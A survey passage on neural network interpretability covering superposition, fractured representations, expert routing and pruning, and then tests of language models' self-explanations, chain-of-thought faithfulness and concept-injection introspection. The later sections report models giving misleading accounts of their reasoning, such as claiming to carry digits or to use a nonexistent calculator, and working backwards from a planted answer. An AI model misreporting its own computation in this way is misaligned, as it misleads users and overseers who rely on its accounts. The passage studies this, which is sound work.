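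Overlaps can be much smaller in a wide layer. Shi and colleagues give a standard lower bound, which states that among d unit-length directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))). For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, so the arrangement above cannot be improved. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03, which is about the typical overlap between random directions. Small overlaps can still add up if many features are active together. Shi and colleagues report that a linear readout able to handle every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width roughly proportional to k.

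The choice of readout also affects what an analyst can detect. A single neuron can represent two features if its activation equals the first feature's value minus the second's. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly when they are sparse, but the best linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of either. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

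### What the 2022 toy models did

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values f into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, which were learned rather than chosen by hand, and b is a list of constants. When the features were sparse, the trained networks represented more features than they had neurons, and some arrived at the 120-degree arrangement. Negative values in b help by cancelling small positive interference.

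Sharing units also made the networks easier to fool. An adversary can choose a small change to the input that activates many overlapping directions at once, so that their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

The researchers supplied the features in these toy models, so they could count them. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, and mixed neurons alone do not establish superposition. Neurons can also be mixed because the features are rotated relative to them, and mixed neurons occur even in models with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

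### Computing with shared neurons

A layer has to compute new features as well as store existing ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition when it has fewer neurons than output features. An output feature might be "in French AND mentions a dog", and a layer might have to compute thousands of these combinations.

A neural network can store more features than it can compute. In theory, the number of yes-or-no features that m neurons can store grows exponentially with m. For certain families of logical tasks, though, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network of fixed depth can compute at most about m²/log m outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two constructions that work within this limit. One handles circuits about m^1.5 features wide, and the other gets close to m² by applying a threshold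 after every stage. For 1,000 neurons, that is roughly 30,000 and a million features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These designs are theoretical, and training might never find them. A 2025 experiment by Braun and colleagues seemed to show that training could. They trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

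*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides better evidence, from a version of the task without the mixing. The network learned only half of the 100 features when trained with the usual squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when the penalty was the fourth power of the error. This is plausible because ignoring 50 features, with an error of 1 on each, gives a total loss of 50 under either penalty. Learning all 100 with an error of 0.8 on each gives a loss of 64 under squared error but only 41 under the fourth power.

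In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activation onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence for shared computation in that network. But training required an unusual penalty to produce this result, so it remains unclear how often ordinary training does the same.

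*The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that knowing a larger network has fewer neurons than features does not establish which mechanism it uses, because several are consistent with that fact. It also points out that a low average error can be misleading, since a layer with an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ can still fail on most inputs. As a smaller example, if a layer computes a million outputs and gets each one wrong on one input in 100,000, the average input still produces ten errors.

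A combination of features may be readable from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 that every pairwise AND can be read from the activations of suitable random networks with no training.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The superposition hypothesis attributes sharing to a shortage of neurons. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that networks can become entangled without any shortage. In what they call a fractured entangled representation, the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept (fracture), and functions that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code. Its opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears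 once and independent functions stay separate.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The visitor chose parents from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to make the next generation, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, and one line of descent eventually led to a picture of a skull.

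Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures were practically identical. Because the inputs are pixel positions, each neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture, so the two networks can be compared neuron by neuron.

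In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had irregular patches in all 12 of its inner layers and became symmetric only at the output. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, but in the trained version, weights that changed the apple's size also altered its stem.

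### Is the disorder real?

The trained network might be orderly along directions other than its neurons, so Kumar and colleagues redrew its activations along the directions in which they varied most. They found slightly more order, though far less than in the evolved network. They also changed the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then varying one weight. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still broke up.

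This makes a simple rotation unlikely but does not rule it out. A random direction in the greenhouse network would usually disturb both the fan and the heater, even though two particular directions separate them perfectly. Nonlinear divisions are also untested.

Networks with only ReLU neurons showed the same disorder, so it doesn't require the unusual neurons in the other networks, some of which compute sines or bell curves. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers three pictures, all notable finds among thousands, and that people judged the order by eye. Kumar and colleagues published every weight variation, so readers can check whether the examples are typical.

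There is much less evidence from large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether its mechanisms had merged or more data had merely hidden the problem.

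Gradient descent may not be the cause of the entanglement. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley set Picbreeder images as fixed targets for the evolutionary algorithm, with no people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. In the skull image's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, before anything looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Nothing in a search aimed directly at the finished image favours finding symmetry first. This fits the simulations of Kashtan and colleagues, in which fixed goals also led to entangled systems.

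### Forgetting and learning faster

Two follow-up papers appeared in November 2026, both with authors from the original team. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the difference in internals affects how much networks forget when retrained. They retrained networks on one part of a picture, alternating between the original and a variation such as an open mouth, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. On the four variations that suited the evolved networks, those networks forgot less than the trained ones. When the variation was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a great deal.

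The test favours the evolved networks, because Lehman and Stanley made the four variations by changing a single weight in each evolved network. They therefore tried two more targets from an image-editing program. The evolved network again forgot less in the long run, although its advantage in pixel error appeared only after 26 to 67 rounds, and not every target they tried worked equally well. In another control, they trained ordinary networks to treat pixels as similar whenever the evolved network did. This significantly reduced forgetting in three of the four tasks, so the evolved networks' peculiar wiring cannot fully explain why they forget less.

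Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network during training that tried to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and they penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular neurons, though not from every random starting point.

They also tried the method on division modulo 97, a task on which a network can learn its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With weight decay, the best version cut the median time to solve new problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, it cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs never solved new problems. Gradient descent can evidently find more regular solutions when the score rewards them, so it does not inevitably produce fracture.

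### Shortage and waste

Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy models make this doubtful as a general account, because in them superposition arises from a shortage of dimensions alone, and each feature still has one direction. Superposition also saves neurons, though it causes some interference, while fracture uses extra neurons to do the same thing more than once.

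Adding neurons helps distinguish overlap from fracture. In a 2026 experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, the overlaps between learned directions disappeared once a network had as many dimensions as features. By contrast, the more spare neurons Lehman and Stanley added to the evolved picture networks, the more the networks forgot. They think retraining turned the spare neurons into new, unrelated features. Forgetting is only an indirect measure of fracture, but a shortage of neurons would not easily explain the result.

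| | Rotated features | Superposition | Fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why neurons are mixed | Directions do not line up with neurons | Features outnumber neurons | Training built the same function several times |
| Effect on economy | None | Saves neurons | Wastes neurons |
| Effect of more neurons | None expected | Less need to overlap | Possibly more fracture |
| What to look for | A rotation that separates the functions | Many overlapping directions, few active at once | Duplicate mechanisms used in different contexts |

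A network can have all of these at once, so finding mixed neurons does not show that the system is efficient or that good performance requires its complexity.

### When the architecture supplies the modules

Some networks have divisions built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer typically contains 8 to 128 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. One might hope that each expert would handle a different subject, such as medicine or mathematics.

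In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert in two language models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, had one coherent subject. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features from activations, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. A language model described each feature in words, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with one coherent subject would all fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6. On average, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

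The experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. A score of 1 is a strict standard, since a broad subject like medicine could reasonably cover several of the 50 groups, but it would be unlikely to cover 11.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, as in superposition, features that rarely occur together interfere less, so one expert may handle unrelated topics more easily than closely related ones. Second, training usually penalises uneven use of experts. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router can use the experts evenly only by splitting each subject among them.

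The built-in boundaries between experts still help with interpretation. Descriptions that combined several features predicted an expert's use better than descriptions based on the tokens it received, scoring 0.49 against 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b. But these scores only measure how well the descriptions predict when an expert runs. They don't show what would stop working without it, and an expert isn't necessarily a module just because it is a separate part of the architecture.

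### How much of a network is surplus?

A trained network can be far from the most economical design. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) removed 94 per cent of the weights in a network that draws a Picbreeder image, taking it from 5,477 weights to 343. Within each layer, they repeatedly found pairs of neurons with nearly the same response, deleted one of each pair and retrained the network.

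Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand to compute the absolute value of a number and some more complicated symmetric functions. Only two of the 20 neurons in each layer contributed to the output, but networks with only two neurons per layer failed to learn when trained from random weights. The extra neurons may have been necessary for training to succeed, even though a finished network could work without them.

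Neural networks also have room for additional functions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites 2019 work in which researchers trained a network of fixed size to handle several unrelated tasks, which would be impossible if one task used all its capacity.

Most of these figures come from networks that draw pictures or fit curves, so they do not measure the surplus in a large language model. But they show that a network can perform well despite a great deal of waste. Wyeth's argument about compression therefore cannot explain the disorder in a network that can lose most of its weights and still perform well.

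Removing surplus neurons can make a network easier to understand. After Do and colleagues pruned their network, the remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetric patterns. The researchers tested this by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Removing near-duplicate neurons left some weights that passed the test, while three standard pruning methods left none. All the methods reduced the network to the same size, so the difference depended more on which connections remained than on how many.

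## Asking the system how it works

The cheapest way to investigate a system that produces language is to ask it for an explanation, which takes only black-box access. The greenhouse network cannot answer, but a language model will give reasons for almost any output. What those reasons are worth depends on which question they answer:

- Which inputs mattered?
- What rule does the behaviour follow?
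- What mechanism computed the output?

Suppose the greenhouse network came with a label that read "The fan follows the day's high, because one neuron copies it." The label gives the right input and, in a frost-free climate, the right rule, but the wrong mechanism. A gardener there could use it to predict the fan correctly every day. The error about the mechanism would affect predictions only on impossible days, when the low is above the high. But an engineer who used the label to disconnect the fan would look for a neuron that does not exist, and removing either of the real ones would also break the heater.

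### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models make the same kind of mistake about themselves. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which internal features contributed to the answer when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit exactly. It works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Combining the two paths gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

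When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens to get 9. They checked that the model had used the same two paths for the sum in that conversation.

The self-report is correct about the inputs. It is also correct about the rule, because the schoolbook method gives the same sums, and partly correct about the mechanism, because the model does look up 6 + 9. But Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. The model does not need to carry, because an estimate near 92 already includes the extra ten.

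The researchers also replaced the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, in a text where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the table. The evidence that the model doesn't carry digits is weaker, because the tracing method gave a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured a small fraction of the mechanism, so it could have missed a carry.

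*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a direct search for the carry inside a language model doing addition. The researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced activations with those from a second sum, and checked whether the answer changed as if the carry had switched on or off. This seemed to work as long as the second sum always reversed the carry. But reversing the carry also changed the tens digit of the answer, so the activations may have represented only that digit. With randomly chosen second sums, the search failed completely.

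A network could in principle add by carrying. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of 55555 + 44445, where a carry has to pass through every digit. A network that always gets such sums right needs some way to handle this, so another system's report that it carries might be true. The features also occur outside Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that track the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum.

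### Why the explanation can miss the mechanism

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a new computation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this computation need not use whatever produced the answer. The network now processes a text that contains both the question and the answer, and it could make up a plausible explanation from those alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can report on its earlier activations. The next section covers attempts to plant concepts in a model and to train models to explain themselves.

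Training also favours plausible explanations. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation of 36 + 59 and its actual calculation to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whose human writers had carried the 1. It learned to calculate because gradient descent strengthened whatever circuits reduced its errors. Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the circuit. People who rate a model's explanations cannot make that comparison either, so they can only reward explanations that sound right to them.

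Some mechanisms have no everyday name. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs, and add by manipulating it. The method resembles arithmetic on a clock face. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, with 0 at the top, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model also uses to work out which month comes six months after August. Ordinary explanations of addition do not mention angles, so a model that imitates those explanations is unlikely to mention them either.

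A fourth reason, which is an argument rather than an experimental finding, applies to systems without separable parts. Such a system has no short list of parts to report, so a short answer about how it works has to omit or distort most of the computation.

This argument applies only to the mechanism. A system without separable parts could still describe its behaviour correctly. For example, "The fan follows the high" would still be true of the greenhouse network even if no directions in its activations separated the fan from the heater.

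The arithmetic case does not support the argument either. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two paths as modular, with one circuit for the ones digit and another for the size of the sum. An accurate self-report could therefore have listed a few parts, but the model's self-report described something else. A proper test would compare the self-reports of two systems that behave identically, only one of which has modules.

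### The human precedent

People also give confident explanations that miss the cause. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

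Nisbett and Wilson propose that people in this situation judge what would be a plausible cause of their choice, rather than remembering how they decided. The weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. On this account, a self-report is right when the true cause is an obvious one.

Accuracy alone is a poor test of introspection, so Nisbett and Wilson compared self-reports with the guesses of outsiders. The experimenters varied details in a job applicant's file, such as whether she spilled coffee at the interview. Participants read the file and then said how much each detail had influenced their judgements of her. Outsiders, who never saw the file, guessed the influence of the same details. For judgements of her intelligence, the participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of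 0.98. For how much the participants liked her, their reports had a correlation of −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results do not show how often people are usually wrong. They also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The comparison with an outsider is useful for language models even if models and people go wrong for different reasons.

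### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these steps can affect the answer, because the model processes each one as it produces the next. But they may not be the only influence on the answer, or the main one.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote such steps. The model computed the square root of 0.64 when a problem required it. When another problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In a third case, the prompt suggested that the final answer, found by multiplying the cosine by 5, was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

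The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the suggested answer, a test that anyone with black-box access could run. The reasoning about the cosine followed the suggestion every time, while the reasoning about the square root always reached the correct result.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its output unless someone verifies it. The paper sets four necessary conditions for a faithful account. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is questionable, because a faithful description of unsound reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly, but they still require soundness.

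Their evidence mostly concerns the other three. In one experiment they cite, researchers put an answer into the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledged using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Other models made an error in a written step and then continued with the correct value, for example by giving a triangle's longest side as 16 in one line and using 13 in the next. The correction must have come from computation missing from the written steps.

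Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or a safety claim relied on the written steps as an account of the model's computation.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted answers can overstate unfaithfulness. These tests also become less informative as models improve, because when the planted answer doesn't affect a model's response, the explanation has no reason to mention it. And finding cases where explanations fail doesn't show how far an ordinary explanation can be trusted.

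### What self-explanations help to predict

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's other answers. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In a typical trial, a model read a patient's details, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. The observer, a second model, then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

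The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33 per cent.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from the least informative model reduced the observer's wrong predictions by 11 per cent, while those from the most informative reduced them by 37 per cent. These are net figures, since an explanation can also spoil a prediction that would have been right. Averaged over the models, the reduction was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

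Mayne and colleagues used five observers, and between 5 and 15 per cent of the models' explanations led all five to the wrong prediction. When the models predicted people's incomes, such failures were more common if education or occupation changed, but no more common if sex, race or age did. This looks more like difficulty in describing how the model weighed the relevant facts than like hidden social bias.

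Mayne and colleagues also made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson recommend. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but across the families the substitutes were still about nine-tenths as useful. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes.

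The outsider had the advantage of answering the same question, but it was explaining its own answer and had not studied the other model. An outsider that had seen many of that model's past answers might close the gap. Most of what makes these explanations useful is therefore available without introspection, although there is some evidence that introspection adds a little.

This positive result is compatible with the failures Barez and colleagues describe, because the two papers use "faithfulness" differently. Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation reveals which inputs mattered and what rule the answers follow, while Barez and colleagues ask whether it describes the causes that produced the answer. The label on the greenhouse network would do well on the first test and fail the second. The prediction results also come mainly from yes-or-no questions in which the models had no clear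 reason to mislead anyone, so they provide little evidence about systems that do have such a reason.

### Evidence that an explanation uses the real cause

An analyst has to look inside the system to claim that an explanation draws on whatever caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh sets out the evidence this requires, using a cause that the experimenter controls. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three small language models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why, the models attributed their answers to the cue in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of explanations.

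If the explanation does not mention the cue, the computation behind it may or may not use the cue. The text is the same in both cases.

Researchers can look for the cue inside the network in several ways, but each can give a positive result for an uninteresting reason. Eftekharizadeh therefore pairs each kind of evidence with a control that removes the information about the cue but otherwise keeps the procedure as similar as possible.

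| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Less interesting reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text | Test other components of the same kind in the same layers |
| Copying activations from the answering stage alters the explanation | Any inserted activations would alter it | Copy activations from a run with a different cue |
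| A direction reveals which option the cue named, and editing it alters the explanation | The fitting procedure produces influential directions anyway | Fit a direction after scrambling the cue labels |

Only the difference between the real result and the control counts as evidence. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering stage, the explanation's next-word probabilities shifted by 0.194 with the original cue and by 0.189 with a different cue in the control, so almost none of the effect depended on which cue the model was given.

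The most impressive result came from a direction that predicted the cued option with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is perfect). Editing this direction clearly changed the explanation. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so the result failed the standard, which requires less than half. A random direction with similar statistical properties had a much smaller effect, so the result would have passed under that more common control.

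A model that fails a control might still use the cue in its explanation, either at another place in the network or in a form that the method cannot detect, so Eftekharizadeh records such a result as "not established". A fourth model met the standard on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size. Changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the answer, and that agreement, rather than the cue itself, might have caused the effect.

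The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the experiment used one kind of cue, so the results may not hold for larger systems. The controls are still useful more widely.

### Testing an answer

An analyst with black-box access cannot run these controls, but can still test a self-report as a hypothesis about behaviour. For example, Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, so it would avoid taking active measures.

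1. Turn the explanation into a rule that could prove false. Here the rule is that the car continues straight on whenever the numbers are equal.
2. Choose a change that should make no difference under the rule, and write down the prediction before testing it. Swapping the men and women leaves the numbers equal, so the car should still continue. Where the rule names a deciding factor, change that as well.
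3. Ask someone who has seen the question and the answer, but not the explanation, to make the same prediction. If they do equally well over a set of such tests, the explanation has added nothing.
4. Put the altered question to the system in a new conversation, so that it cannot simply stay consistent with its earlier explanation. Repeat it several times, because answers vary. For one model, Mayne and colleagues estimated that random variation alone would limit even a perfect observer to a gain of 78 per cent.
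5. Reject or narrow the rule if the prediction fails. With the men and women swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer to each version, so an analyst would need repeated runs to tell a stable preference from chance.
6. If the rule passes, rely on it only for inputs like those tested, and do not treat it as a description of the mechanism. Every two-digit sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets right is also what the schoolbook method predicts.

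## Testing and training reports of internal states

When a model's explanation mentions a planted cue, the model may just have reread the cue in the prompt. In a stricter test, researchers plant something in the activations that appears nowhere in the text and check whether the model's self-report changes to match. Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and set four criteria for calling the result introspection.

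| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims to know a fact that it does not know |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different report | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it the phrase |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model writes several sentences about bread and infers from them that it is preoccupied with bread |
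| Metacognitive representation | The network represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it | A model completes "I am thinking about" with a word that an experimenter has made more likely |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to carry the 1 when adding fails the first criterion, accuracy. The last criterion, that the model represents having the thought it reports, is the hardest to test. If an experimenter stimulates neurons that favour the word "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, the answer "I am thinking about love" would be accurate, grounded and internal, even if the model never represented having that thought. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An impulse to write "love" would not by itself make the model answer "yes", so a correct answer requires a further step. Lindsey counts this only as indirect evidence of a metacognitive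 representation.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey's method is called concept injection.

1. Find a direction for the concept. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average recording for other words leaves a vector for whatever is particular to bread.
2. Write a new prompt, which explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and does so on only some trials. It ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
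3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model processes the question and writes its answer.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.
5. Repeat the trial without the vector, to find out how often the model claims a detection when there is nothing to detect.

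Some later studies set the strength relative to the length of the activation vector. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, so a strength of 0.2 adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 times the concept's direction. If that direction is (1, 0), the result is (4, 4).

Only a narrow range of injection strengths is useful, because models usually don't report a weak injection and a strong one takes over the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" described seeing a faint speck of it. With injections at late layers, answers sometimes failed the internality criterion because the model denied detecting anything, wrote the concept's name where it did not belong, and only then claimed a detection.

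Lindsey tested nine production Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models produced a false positive in 100 trials without an injection.

An injection might make a model more inclined to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also claim a detection only because doing so lets it mention the concept. When the prompt told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 per cent.

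In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement about its own output apparently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

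### How often other models succeed

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models, using 821 concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to six models that also accept images. Where the table gives a range, its two ends are results from injecting at different layers.

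| Model | Claims a detection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 each |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, shown a blank image (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |

The zero false-alarm counts are limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If Qwen's true rate were 10 per cent, 30 trials would still produce no false alarms about 4 per cent of the time. The success rates are also close to best cases, because researchers usually search for the layer and strength that work best.

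Of the six image models, only Gemma reliably named injected concepts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported a detection in 61 per cent of injection trials but named the concept in only 3 per cent. When prompted only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 9 per cent of trials.

### Inside a model that detects injections

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B answers when asked whether a vector has been injected. By default, the model denies an injection. Features in later layers, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "No". Earlier layers contain a very large number of features called evidence carriers, each of which responds to a push in its own direction. An injected vector activates some of these evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes".

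Macar and colleagues tested this by intervening on the gates. Resetting the most important ones to their uninjected values cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying their injected values into a run without an injection made the model claim a detection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. But when the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the reset lowered its success at naming the concept only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore rely on largely different components.

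The same experiments show that the vectors a model detects are not just those that happen to point towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both injections triggered detections, which could not happen if a single direction decided the answer. A single direction still explains part of the result. When they replaced a detectable concept's component along the most relevant direction with one from an undetectable concept, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Replacing everything except that component instead reduced detection to 44.4 per cent.

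The ability to tell injections from controls came from late stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma's answers reported an injection in 42 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage, the ability appeared with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training the model to imitate good answers did not produce it.

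Training can also suppress reports. At a weaker injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In a separate experiment, adding one trained vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. A low detection rate may therefore result more from training that suppresses reports of inner states than from an inability to detect them.

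In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour in the attention heads of three smaller models. They gave the models prompts that listed ten labelled candidates, and injected a vector at one candidate or at none. The model had to give the right label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on its own output.

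The models found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the candidates, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so these figures overstate typical accuracy. The rate of false alarms also varied widely. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

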